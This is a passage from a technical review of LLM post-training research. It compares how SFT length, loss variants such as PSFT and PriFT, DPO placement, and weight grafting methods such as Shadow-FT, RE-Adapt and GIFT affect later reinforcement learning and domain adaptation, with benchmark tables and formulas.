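Repeating data affected the models differently. Mistral NeMo 12B kept improving during SFT for up to four epochs, but its post-RL score stopped improving after two. Qwen3-4B scored much higher after SFT than its base model, but its post-RL score got worse with more epochs. Adding more data without repetition improved Mistral's scores both before and after RL, but improved only the SFT score for Qwen3.

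With the same compute, two epochs on half the examples usually gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both after SFT and after RL. The shortest solutions raised SFT scores quickly because they resembled what the models already wrote, but training on them led to worse models after RL than training on solutions of mixed length.

Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors. The first is validation loss, which is the loss on SFT examples held back from training. It goes up when a model starts to memorise, even while its benchmark scores are still improving. The second is pass@64. To estimate it, they sample $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random set of $k$ of them contains at least one correct answer:

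$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For example, if one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 0.5.

To test the predictors, the researchers fitted a line to about half of the checkpoints and used it to predict the final scores of the rest. The table shows the R-squared of those predictions, averaged over 100 random splits.

| What varied in SFT | Model | SFT score | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
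|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Amount of data and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | Not applicable | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.73 | Not applicable | 0.98 |

Validation loss doesn't apply to the last two rows because models trained on different examples have no fair validation set in common. The improvement over the SFT score is large, but each row is based on only 10 to 17 checkpoints. The table leaves out Qwen3, whose results after RL varied too little for a useful test.

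Pass@64 would not have helped much in predicting how Aphale and Liu's Qwen checkpoints performed in RL, because it stayed between about 90% and 93% at every length of SFT while their RL results diverged widely. Almost every checkpoint could solve almost every problem given 64 attempts, but RL samples only eight at a time. Pass@64 seems most useful when the problems are hard enough that a model still fails some after many attempts.

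*Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly concludes from this line of research that developers should judge a checkpoint by its potential under further training instead of its immediate accuracy. Pass@64 and validation loss estimate that potential, but they don't explain why a checkpoint is easy or hard to improve.

### Near-memorisation without harm

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), Cheng, Yin and colleagues found a case where very long SFT did not reduce what a model could learn from RL. They invented thousands of short biographies and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions about them. Some questions required memorised facts, and others required facts from a text supplied with the question. In the RL stage, the model had to combine the two skills, for instance by finding a person's name in the text and then recalling the occupation of that person's business partner.

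RL started from four checkpoints, taken after 1,000 to 4,000 steps of SFT. The first did poorly after RL because it hadn't yet learned the two skills. Results improved sharply at 2,000 steps and levelled off at around 3,000, when the training loss was about 0.05. By 4,000 steps the loss was about 0.0004 and the model had nearly memorised its data, but it did no worse after RL than the 3,000-step checkpoint. Its entropy had also fallen from 0.129 to 0.071, so a more confident model isn't always harder to improve.

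This training loss was lower than that of the 32-epoch EvoLM-4B model, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the harm in that experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that this model's entropy was about three times as high, although the two groups measured entropy on different texts. Another is that the RL task was new to this model, which had memorised answers to simpler questions and still had to work out how to combine them, whereas EvoLM-4B had memorised solutions to the kind of problem it would meet in RL.

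The content of the SFT data mattered more than how long the model trained on it. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on the two separate skills and another directly on combined questions, then gave both the same RL on combined questions. On questions involving a kind of relationship missing from the training questions, such as who someone's adviser is, the first model scored slightly lower than the second before RL (22.4% compared with 26.1%) but higher afterward (50.5% compared with 33.1%). Across three training runs, the averages after RL were 48.8% and 31.5%. The first model also kept its advantage when both had the same number of SFT examples.

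The model trained on separate skills did better after RL than before it, even with 512 attempts per question. RL had therefore probably taught it to solve questions it could hardly ever solve before, rather than only making existing answers more likely. The model trained on combined questions showed no such gain. With 32 attempts, its SFT checkpoint did about as well as the model after RL.

These questions are much simpler than real mathematics or programming, and the model is small. The result still counts against any general rule that low loss or low entropy after SFT predicts trouble in RL.

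### Gentler forms of supervised fine-tuning

A developer who wants long SFT without the extra confidence can change the loss. Proximal SFT, or PSFT, limits how quickly the probability of any token can rise. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrowed the idea from PPO, the RL algorithm used for the walking robot. They keep a recent copy of the model and compare the two models' probabilities for each training token:

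$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}, \qquad \text{objective} = \min\left(r,\ 1+\epsilon\right)$$

The model is trained to increase this objective. Once $r$ passes $1+\epsilon$, the token contributes no gradient. With $\epsilon = 0.28$, a token whose probability was 10% in the copy can rise to 12.8% before training stops raising it. The researchers update the copy every few steps, so the model can still change a lot in small steps. When they never updated the copy, the model learned very little.

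They then gave ordinary SFT and PSFT models the same RL. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | SFT, before and after RL | PSFT, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.0 → 52.4 | 47.0 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 → 40.5 | 35.9 → 41.8 |

In both cases, the PSFT model started about a point behind and finished about a point ahead. This is some evidence of better plasticity, but the differences are small.

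PSFT had a much bigger advantage on tests outside mathematics, mostly because it caused less forgetting. On those tests, RL raised the PSFT version of Llama from 59.3 to 62.0 and the SFT version from 50.5 to 53.2, a gain of 2.7 points for each. RL did not reverse the damage from ordinary SFT. The SFT version's score for following precise instructions had fallen from 78.1 to 33.5, and after RL it was 31.9.

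The effect on preference tuning was larger. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the preferred responses from a human-value dataset, then ran DPO. They measured how often a judge preferred the models' answers to a reference model's on the AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard tests.

| First stage | AlpacaEval 2, before and after DPO | Arena-Hard, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
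| SFT | 12.2% → 17.0% | 17.9% → 26.5% |
| PSFT | 11.8% → 23.3% | 11.4% → 36.4% |
| PSFT with twice as many steps | 12.0% → 19.3% | 17.4% → 30.2% |

On Arena-Hard, the shorter PSFT run was 6.5 points behind ordinary SFT before DPO and 9.9 points ahead after it. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that how a developer runs one alignment stage can affect how much the model learns from a different kind of stage. Doubling the number of PSFT steps raised the Arena-Hard score before DPO but lowered it afterwards, so the gentler loss did not remove the drawback of a longer stage.

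*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss in a different way, by giving less weight to tokens that the original model was very unlikely to produce. Earlier methods, such as DFT, weight each token by its probability under the model as it trains. *PriFT* found that this creates a feedback loop, because giving likely tokens more weight makes them still more likely, which raises their weight again. PriFT avoids the loop by taking its weights from a frozen copy of the model from before SFT.

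The simplest version weights each token by the frozen model's probability for it. A second version either keeps a token or ignores it. It adds up the frozen model's probabilities for the training token and all other tokens that are no more likely, and keeps the training token if the total is at least 50%. If four possible tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, their totals are 100%, 60%, 30% and 10%, so training would keep either of the first two. This version can keep a reasonable choice in a difficult passage even if its probability was only moderate.

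The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy averaged over 16 attempts at each mathematics problem.

| First stage | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.2 | 42.7 | 19.5 |
| DFT | 36.4 | 39.6 | 3.3 |
| PriFT, weighted by probability | 36.7 | 46.2 | 9.6 |
| PriFT, keeping or ignoring tokens | 39.2 | 47.7 | 8.4 |

Ordinary SFT gained by far the most from RL, but it didn't have the highest score before or after. SFT had lowered the base model's score from 29.9 to 23.2, so part of this gain was again recovered ability. PriFT produced the best final model, but this isn't clear evidence that it preserves plasticity better than SFT, because its lead shrank from 16 points to 5 during RL. With 16 attempts per problem, SFT and the probability-weighted version of PriFT both finished at about 70%.

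DFT looks less plastic than SFT in this experiment, because it started 13 points ahead and finished 3 behind. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT stayed ahead after RL, so the result depends on the model.

### Longer stages and added stages

These experiments change the length of one SFT stage, its examples or how it calculates the loss, and then add one stage of RL or DPO. None of them splits the same SFT training into different numbers of stages. EvoLM-4B shows the harm from training on one dataset for 32 epochs, but sixteen stages of two epochs each on different data might have a different effect.

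Repeating the same examples and adding a new stage could easily have different effects. Repetition drives the loss towards zero and makes the model very confident about those examples. A new stage brings examples the model hasn't memorised, and its mistakes on them could make it less confident again. In the four-stage chain of SFT on Qwen2.5-1.5B, entropy fell at every stage but rose again after the final refresh with general data, so new stages can raise or lower a model's confidence.

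Thirty-two epochs is also far more than most developers would use. The results of *EvoLM* support the common choice of about three. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), training for several epochs helps when SFT is the last stage, but earlier checkpoints can be better starting points for RL. Still, Kang and colleagues and Aphale and Liu both saw the harm within eight epochs, so it is not limited to extreme cases.

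Kang and colleagues' work with Qwen3-4B comes closest to testing an added stage, because they also ran RL directly on the base model. Most of their SFT datasets led to a worse final result than skipping SFT. But SFT on the longest solutions improved the result, and a mixture of the longest and shortest solutions gave the best Qwen3 model in the study. The models that received SFT all went through the same number of stages, and whether SFT helped depended on the examples used.

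## Preference tuning placed before reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues tested skipping SFT before RL, whereas Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, tested adding a stage of preference tuning (DPO) between the two. They gave an open seven-billion-parameter reasoning model 1,000 steps of RL, starting either directly after SFT or after SFT and DPO. After RL, the version with DPO averaged 74.1 on ten benchmarks, and the version without it averaged 71.9. An added stage can therefore leave a better starting point, but this result doesn't show that the model became better at learning, because DPO had already put it ahead before RL began.

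### How DPO and delta learning work

*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) writes the DPO loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)\right]$$

The quantity $\Delta$ measures how far training has separated the two responses in a pair:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

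The prompt is $x$, the preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The model in training gives the responses probabilities $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen reference model, usually the checkpoint where DPO starts, gives them probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sensitive the loss is to $\Delta$. If the reference is the starting checkpoint, the two models are identical at first, so $\Delta$ is 0 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

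If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, $\Delta$ rises to $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. It reaches the same value if the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. The DPO loss depends only on $\Delta$, so unlike SFT, DPO doesn't require the model to imitate the preferred response.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a preference pair can improve a model even if neither response is better than what the model already writes, as long as one is clearly better than the other. They tested the idea by counting bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to turn nearly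 every word into a heading. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the average barely changed.

The effect on general ability is much smaller. Geng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preference pairs written by weaker models. DPO raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the preferred responses alone lowered it to 56.1.

For Olmo 3, the preferred responses came from Qwen3-32B, which averages 83.2 on the ten benchmarks, and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, which averages 35.1. An early SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 averaged 70.3. More SFT on the preferred responses lowered this to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the extra SFT hurt because the preferred responses were worse than those the model had already learned from in SFT. Both runs added one stage and used the same preferred responses, so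 the number of stages can't explain the difference in scores. Running RL from the checkpoint with extra SFT would show whether a stage that lowers scores also makes RL less effective.

### A higher final score without a larger gain

The table gives the scores before and after RL from each starting point. The last two columns show which starting point finished higher and which gained more, or lost less, during RL.

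| Benchmark | From SFT | From SFT and DPO | Higher final score | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.9 → 77.4 | 74.8 → 77.9 | DPO | DPO |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 84.1 → 83.2 | 83.7 → 86.8 | DPO | DPO |
| GPQA (science) | 45.8 → 42.7 | 48.6 → 50.2 | DPO | DPO |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 → 63.1 | 60.6 → 62.9 | SFT | SFT |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 77.2 → 78.5 | 79.1 → 80.1 | DPO | SFT |
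| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 → 62.4 | 62.7 → 64.2 | DPO | SFT |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 69.6 → 70.0 | 74.6 → 73.2 | DPO | SFT |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 88.2 → 87.9 | 91.4 → 89.9 | DPO | SFT |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 67.8 → 70.7 | 75.1 → 73.4 | DPO | SFT |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 → 82.8 | 75.9 → 82.3 | SFT | DPO |
| Average | 70.1 → 71.9 | 72.7 → 74.1 | DPO | SFT |

The DPO start finished ahead on eight of the ten benchmarks. The SFT start finished slightly ahead on the other two, ZebraLogic and IFEval, although Ettinger and colleagues write that it never ended up better. The SFT start also gained slightly more during RL, an average of 1.8 points compared with 1.4 for the DPO start.

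The run that started from the DPO checkpoint both finished higher and gained more only on MMLU, BigBench-Hard and GPQA. BigBench-Hard is the best evidence of improved plasticity, because the DPO run began 0.4 points behind and finished 3.6 ahead. The difference on MMLU is too small to mean much. The 7.5-point lead on GPQA is the largest in the table, but it may be partly due to chance. The released seven-billion-parameter model, which also went through RL from the DPO checkpoint, averaged only 46.2 on GPQA over three runs, lower than the DPO checkpoint scored before RL. On BigBench-Hard, the released model scored 86.6, almost the same as the DPO run in the comparison.

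On AGIEval, both years of AIME and the two coding tests, the model that started RL from the DPO checkpoint finished ahead of the one that started from the SFT checkpoint only because its scores were higher before RL. Its scores on AIME 2024 and the coding tests fell slightly during RL. On IFEval, by contrast, DPO had lowered the score by two points. RL then raised it more than it raised the SFT model's score, but the DPO model still finished slightly behind.

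Each result after RL comes from a single run, so a difference of 0.3 or 0.4 points in average gain is no evidence that DPO reduced plasticity. The model that started RL after DPO also had less room to improve. Its 2.2-point lead in the final average is more believable, although half of it comes from GPQA and BigBench-Hard.

The training curves suggest that the DPO start's advantage lasts on tasks that RL does little to improve. On AlpacaEval, where RL made little difference, the DPO start stayed ahead throughout. On OMEGA, a mathematics test that resembles some of the RL problems, both models ended at about the same level. On AIME 2025, the DPO start improved little further during RL, and the SFT start narrowed the gap from 5.1 points to 1.8. More RL might have closed that gap, but it would probably not have helped much on AlpacaEval.

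The two models also trained on slightly different problems. Before RL, Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem from the starting checkpoint and removed the problems it solved at least six times. This removed some problems for the DPO checkpoint that stayed in the SFT checkpoint's set. The difference probably doesn't explain the result, because the SFT checkpoint did about as well when it trained on the problems chosen for the DPO checkpoint.

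The RL program discarded groups of answers with identical rewards and sampled more until the batch was full, which may also have helped the run that started from the DPO model. A more confident model lost less of each batch this way than it would have with plain GRPO.

### Lower entropy with more correct answers

The DPO checkpoint had lower token entropy than the SFT checkpoint. Low entropy went with poor RL results in several of the SFT experiments, but it did no obvious harm here. Ettinger and colleagues explain this by pass@k, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in k attempts, which had also helped predict RL results after SFT. The DPO checkpoint had a higher pass@k on AIME than the SFT checkpoint, even with 32 attempts. RL can then train the model to find those correct answers more reliably.

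Entropy can fall while pass@k rises if most of the answers a model stops giving are wrong. Suppose one model spreads its attempts evenly over 20 answers and another over four, and both sets include the correct answer. The second model has much lower entropy, but its pass@8, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts, is 90%, compared with 34% for the first.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) gives an example of RL making a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the same dataset with each method, the RL model scored higher than the SFT model on the Minerva mathematics test with one attempt per problem (40.8% compared with 36.0%), but lower with 256 attempts (55.2% compared with 66.9%). A stage that widens the range of problems a model can sometimes solve could therefore be useful before RL.

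However, Olmo 3's AIME scores only weakly support this explanation. The DPO checkpoint had the higher pass@k on AIME, so RL should have had more correct answers to reinforce. But after RL, the checkpoint's score had risen by only 1.5 points on the 2025 problems and fallen by 1.4 on the 2024 ones. Perhaps 1,000 steps were too few, or the correct answers that appeared only after many attempts were too rare for RL to reinforce.

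DPO doesn't always widen the range of solvable problems either. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models to solve logic problems with steps that a program can check. The SFT and DPO versions of its four-billion-parameter model solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version also solved 25 that the SFT version never did, but failed on eight that the SFT version had solved. On 180 held-out problems, DPO hardly changed the chance of solving a problem at least once in four attempts (71.5% to 71.8%), but raised the chance of solving it in all four from 40.9% to 43.9%. DPO had already provided some of the consistency that RL usually adds, which might leave less for a later RL stage to gain.

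Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, checked for this problem before starting RL. They used two DPO stages to prepare an already tuned open model for RL on legal and other professional tasks. Since these tasks have graded rewards instead of right or wrong answers, they measured the expected best reward among $k$ attempts. DPO raised it at every $k$ they tried, on all four groups of held-out tasks. This is a good sign for RL, but it is a forecast rather than a comparison of RL runs.

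A comparison without DPO gives cleaner evidence that entropy and accuracy don't determine how well RL will work. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own responses and learns from a teacher's probabilities for each token. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared this method with SFT on the same responses, then ran RL from both. The SFT checkpoints began RL slightly ahead on average but stopped improving by step 100, while the distilled ones were still improving at step 260. Even checkpoints with similar entropy gained different amounts. Because the starting scores were close, this is stronger evidence of a difference in plasticity than the Olmo 3 averages. However, the paper compared methods for a single stage, so it doesn't show the effect of adding another.

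### When a faulty setting looks like a cost of the stage

Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, used Olmo 3's preference data to train Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model. In most layers, a small router sends each token through only six of 64 subnetworks, called experts, so the model uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters at a time. At first, they used ordinary DPO, and the model scored lower than the SFT checkpoint. The same recipe had caused no such drop in a model without experts.

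The cause was load balancing, which keeps the router from overusing a few experts. After each training step, the program slightly raises or lowers a bias for each expert to even out their use. A loss term also discourages uneven use. The developers had chosen the settings for both for pretraining and SFT, where learning rates are far higher. The peak rate was 0.0001 in SFT and 0.00000008 in DPO, 1,250 times lower. DPO therefore made tiny changes to the weights while load balancing kept adjusting the router at its usual pace.

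Liu, Ranjan and colleagues compared two DPO runs that differed only in whether load balancing was on. The router's first choice of expert differed from the SFT checkpoint's for 54% of tokens with load balancing and 5% without it. They also compared the sets of six experts chosen by the SFT checkpoint and by each DPO model, dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in either. This overlap was 0.42 with load balancing and 0.94 without it. For a single token, 0.42 would mean that the sets shared between three and four of their six experts.

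With load balancing off, DPO raised the average score on 12 benchmarks from 71.6 to 72.7, and the later RL and distillation stages raised it to 73.2. The team ran RL only from this repaired DPO checkpoint, so the result doesn't measure how DPO affected plasticity. Anyone who had tested only the first version, with load balancing on, could easily have concluded that preference tuning damages mixture-of-experts models. Comparisons between training chains of different lengths need to rule out this kind of configuration error, since each added stage adds settings that can be wrong.

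### Other pipelines, and a reason to move DPO

Preference tuning before RL was already common in open recipes. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the final RL runs started from DPO models and raised the average score from 64.4 to 64.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 75.9 to 76.0 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Without matching RL runs that start from SFT models, we can't tell whether DPO is the reason these gains are small.

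*InternVL3.5* (2025) comes closer to repeating the Olmo 3 comparison, with models that handle images as well as text. Its preference stage combines the DPO loss with two others, and RL follows. Models that had been through this stage needed fewer RL steps to reach higher scores. Using both stages also gave better results than either alone, with much less GPU time. The time saved is useful in practice even if it comes entirely from a head start.

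In Olmo 3, the DPO checkpoint with the best scores was not the best starting point for RL. For the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues limited how much longer the preferred response could be than the rejected one in conversational data. This shortened the model's answers and lowered its math scores after DPO, but RL training was then steadier and produced a better model. They think this happened because RL cut off answers at 8,000 tokens, and a model with shorter answers could make better use of that limit. If so, the advantage came from shorter answers rather than a greater capacity to learn.

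Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports the opposite experience. Meta found that SFT and DPO could "over-constrain the model" and limit its exploration during RL, which hurt reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore removed more than half of its SFT data as too easy and trained the model with light SFT, then RL, then light DPO. The announcement gives no scores for the different orders and doesn't separate the effect of DPO from that of SFT, so it is much weaker evidence than the Olmo 3 comparison.

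In that comparison, RL slightly lowered the scores of the model that started from DPO on both coding tests and AIME 2024, which fits Meta's concern. That model still finished ahead of the one that started from SFT on all three. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model also went through DPO before RL, and it was still improving when its developers ran out of compute and stopped training after 2,300 RL steps.

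## Domain adaptation from a base model or an instruct model

Training an instruct model on material from a new field adds another stage on top of its earlier fine-tuning. Training the base model avoids this, but the result may not follow instructions well. Several groups have therefore tried training the base model and transferring what it learned into the instruct model. This usually gives better scores than training the instruct model directly. Most of the advantage comes from preserving existing abilities, though, and instruct models often learn the new material about as well.

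### Small gains from tuning an instruct model

*Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning seven instruct models on 2,000 general instructions with highly rated answers. The first trained the instruct model directly. The second, known as grafting, trained its base model and added the resulting weight change to the instruct model. The scores below combine 19 benchmarks in mathematics, code and general knowledge, and average the results of LoRA and training all the weights.

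| Model | Untouched instruct model | Tuned directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.4 | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |

Direct tuning lowered the scores of four of the seven models and never raised a score by more than 1.2 points. Grafting scored higher than direct tuning on all seven, but by only 0.2 points on two of them. Results for six more models were less consistent. Direct tuning lowered Gemma-3-4B's score by almost seven points while grafting raised it by one, but direct tuning scored slightly higher than grafting on Falcon3-10B and Yi-6B.

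These benchmarks mostly test abilities the instruct models already had, and the 2,000 general instructions probably added little to them. A lower score after direct tuning therefore mainly reflects forgetting.

The same pattern appeared with more specialised data. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on three sets of code or mathematics solutions. Direct tuning lowered its average on seven mathematics tests from 74.5 to between 71.2 and 72.6, while grafting raised it to between 75.1 and 77.4. However, 2.4 points of the largest gain, 2.9 points, came from five more correct answers on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

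The gap between the methods was much smaller when the test closely matched the training data. Wu and colleagues trained four vision-language models on 10,000 chart questions and tested them on a benchmark of similar ones. Direct tuning raised the score of the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Vision from 22.1 to 74.4, and grafting raised it to 74.1. The other three models gained 16 to 49 points from direct tuning, and 0.7 to 3.5 points more than that from grafting. An instruct model can evidently learn a new task very well.

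### How grafting works

Grafting takes the change that training made to the base model and adds it to the instruct model, weight by weight:

$$W_{\text{grafted}} = W_{\text{instruct}} + \left(W_{\text{base, tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.52 in the instruct model. If training moves the base weight to 0.53, adding that change of 0.03 to the instruct weight gives a grafted weight of 0.55. The method takes no more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, because the developer still trains only one model. But it requires the base weights, which are not public for some models, including Qwen3-32B.

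Wu and colleagues think grafting works because the two checkpoints are so similar. They measure the difference as

$$\sigma = \frac{\sum |W_{\text{base}} - W_{\text{instruct}}|}{\sum |W_{\text{base}}| + \sum |W_{\text{instruct}}|}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, $\sigma$ averages 1.6%. The denominator counts the weights of both models, so the typical difference is about 3.2% of the size of either model's weights. $\sigma$ was below 5% for every pair measured, and larger models tended to have smaller differences.

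Similarity helps because fine-tuning changes the weights to lower the loss near the starting point. If two checkpoints are close together and the loss has a similar shape around both, a change that helps one should also help the other. But a small average difference between their weights doesn't guarantee this, because fine-tuning updates are small too, and Altaf's random weight changes of that size could ruin a model's mathematical ability. The graft must also preserve what the alignment stages changed, and only a test can show whether it does.

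### The idea's origin in RE-Adapt

Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, arrived at nearly the same method from the opposite direction. They subtracted the base weights from the instruct weights to isolate what instruction tuning had added. They then trained the base model on new text and added the instruction-tuning difference back:

$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{domain}} + \beta\,\Delta_{\text{instruct}}$$

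With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 1, this is grafting. Fleshman and Van Durme set both to 0.5. Chat Vector, a 2023 method, had already added such a difference to a Llama 2 model that had been further pretrained in Traditional Chinese.

Fleshman and Van Durme trained three models on unlabelled news articles from 2020, using a variant of LoRA. They then tested the models on questions about the news, without giving them the articles, and on unrelated general-knowledge questions. The scores measure how much of the reference answer appears in the model's response.

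| Model | Questions | Untouched instruct model | Tuned directly | RE-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | News | 33 | 38 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | Unrelated | 46 | 39 | 52 |
| Gemma 7B | News | 20 | 31 | 33 |
| Gemma 7B | Unrelated | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B | News | 29 | 36 | 37 |
| Mistral 7B | Unrelated | 33 | 27 | 37 |

Direct tuning taught all three models something about the news, and Gemma and Mistral gained nearly as much from it as from RE-Adapt. RE-Adapt had a clearer advantage on the unrelated questions, where direct tuning lowered Llama's score by seven points and Mistral's by six.

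Some of RE-Adapt's lead may come from scaling down the instruction tuning rather than from training the base model on the news. Fleshman and Van Durme found that Llama 3 answered the unrelated questions better when they scaled down its instruction tuning without training it on anything new. A comparison with both scales set to 1 would have separated the two effects.

The base models, which tend to continue a text instead of answering, scored only 12 to 22 on the news questions even after training. Few developers would therefore use the tuned base model as it is, so the practical choice is usually between direct tuning and some form of transfer.

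### Raw text from oil wells

Raw documents are difficult training data for an instruct model because it learns to continue a document when its users want answers. Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, studied this with about 17,000 Portuguese reports on oil-well drilling, full of specialist terms and abbreviations. They trained LoRA adapters on the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for slightly more than one pass through the reports. They then attached each adapter to the corresponding instruct model and asked it questions about drilling records included in the prompt.

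The adapters trained on the base models gave better answers than those trained directly on the instruct models, for both model families and at all five points tested. At full strength, the adapters trained directly on the instruct models always made those models worse than before training.

However, the grafted adapters did not improve the answers at full strength either. The grafted Qwen model scored 68.8%, about the same as the untouched instruct model, and the grafted Llama model scored 63.2%, lower than its untouched version. Both improved only when the researchers weakened the adapter after training, multiplying the update by 0.3 for Qwen, which raised its score to 71.9%, and by 0.4 for Llama, which raised its score to 68.5%. Grafting at full strength was therefore better than direct training mainly because it did less damage.

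The scoring method may explain part of the damage. The experiment used BERTScore, which measures how much of a reference answer the model's answer covers (recall) and how much of the model's answer matches the reference (precision), but not whether the answer is correct. As the grafted adapters got stronger, precision fell below that of the untouched models, while recall stayed above theirs. The models may have picked up useful drilling vocabulary and also started writing more like a drilling report.

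The instruct models improved when Guerra and colleagues trained them directly on example questions and answers about the drilling reports. The best scores rose to 75.7% for Qwen and 75.5% for Llama. No matching run started from a base model, so these results don't show which starting point is better for such data. They do suggest that the main problem was the raw text rather than the subject of drilling.

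### Giving less weight to unlikely words

Plain grafting can do harm even when the data consist of worked answers. In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a modified form of grafting, also called GIFT. They trained models on 2,000 mathematics solutions and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks, averaging scores over 16 attempts per problem. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 medical exam questions.

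| Model and subject | Untouched instruct model | Tuned directly | Grafted | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 16.5 | 8.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, mathematics | 16.8 | 12.2 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 62.6 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 68.8 |

Direct tuning roughly halved the scores of three models. Plain grafting was much better, but it still lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B. It also lowered the score at all six sizes of Qwen2.5 that Ruan and colleagues tried. The score fell from 7.9 to 2.8 at the smallest size, half a billion parameters, and from 50.6 to 48.2 at the largest, 32 billion.

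GIFT also trains the base model and grafts the result, but it weights each token in the training answers by how likely the instruct model finds it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t q_t \left(-\log p_{\text{base}}(y_t)\right), \qquad q_t = p_{\text{instruct}}(y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and each probability is conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token the instruct model gives a probability of 80% counts 40 times as much as one it gives 2%. In ordinary fine-tuning, about 80% of the loss came from tokens the instruct model gave a low probability, and GIFT reduced this share to about 30%. Many low-probability tokens reflect one author's choice of words and matter little to the reasoning.

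It isn't clear how much of the improvement depends on using the instruct model to guide training. When Ruan and colleagues took the token weights from the base model's own probabilities instead, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.0 after grafting, compared with 38.0 for plain grafting and 42.9 for GIFT. More than half of GIFT's advantage over plain grafting therefore came from giving less weight to unlikely tokens. PriFT, which weights tokens similarly, improved on ordinary SFT without any grafting. The missing comparison is a run that applies GIFT's token weights while tuning the instruct model directly.

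The medical results also depend heavily on the test. On new questions from the exam set used in training, direct tuning scored 57.9, slightly above both the untouched model (57.4) and plain grafting (55.9). On MedQA, a different set of medical exam questions, direct tuning lowered the score from 55.2 to 50.0, while plain grafting raised it to 65.6. Direct tuning worked at least as well as plain grafting on the trained task, but it made the model worse at closely related questions.

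### Grafting beliefs

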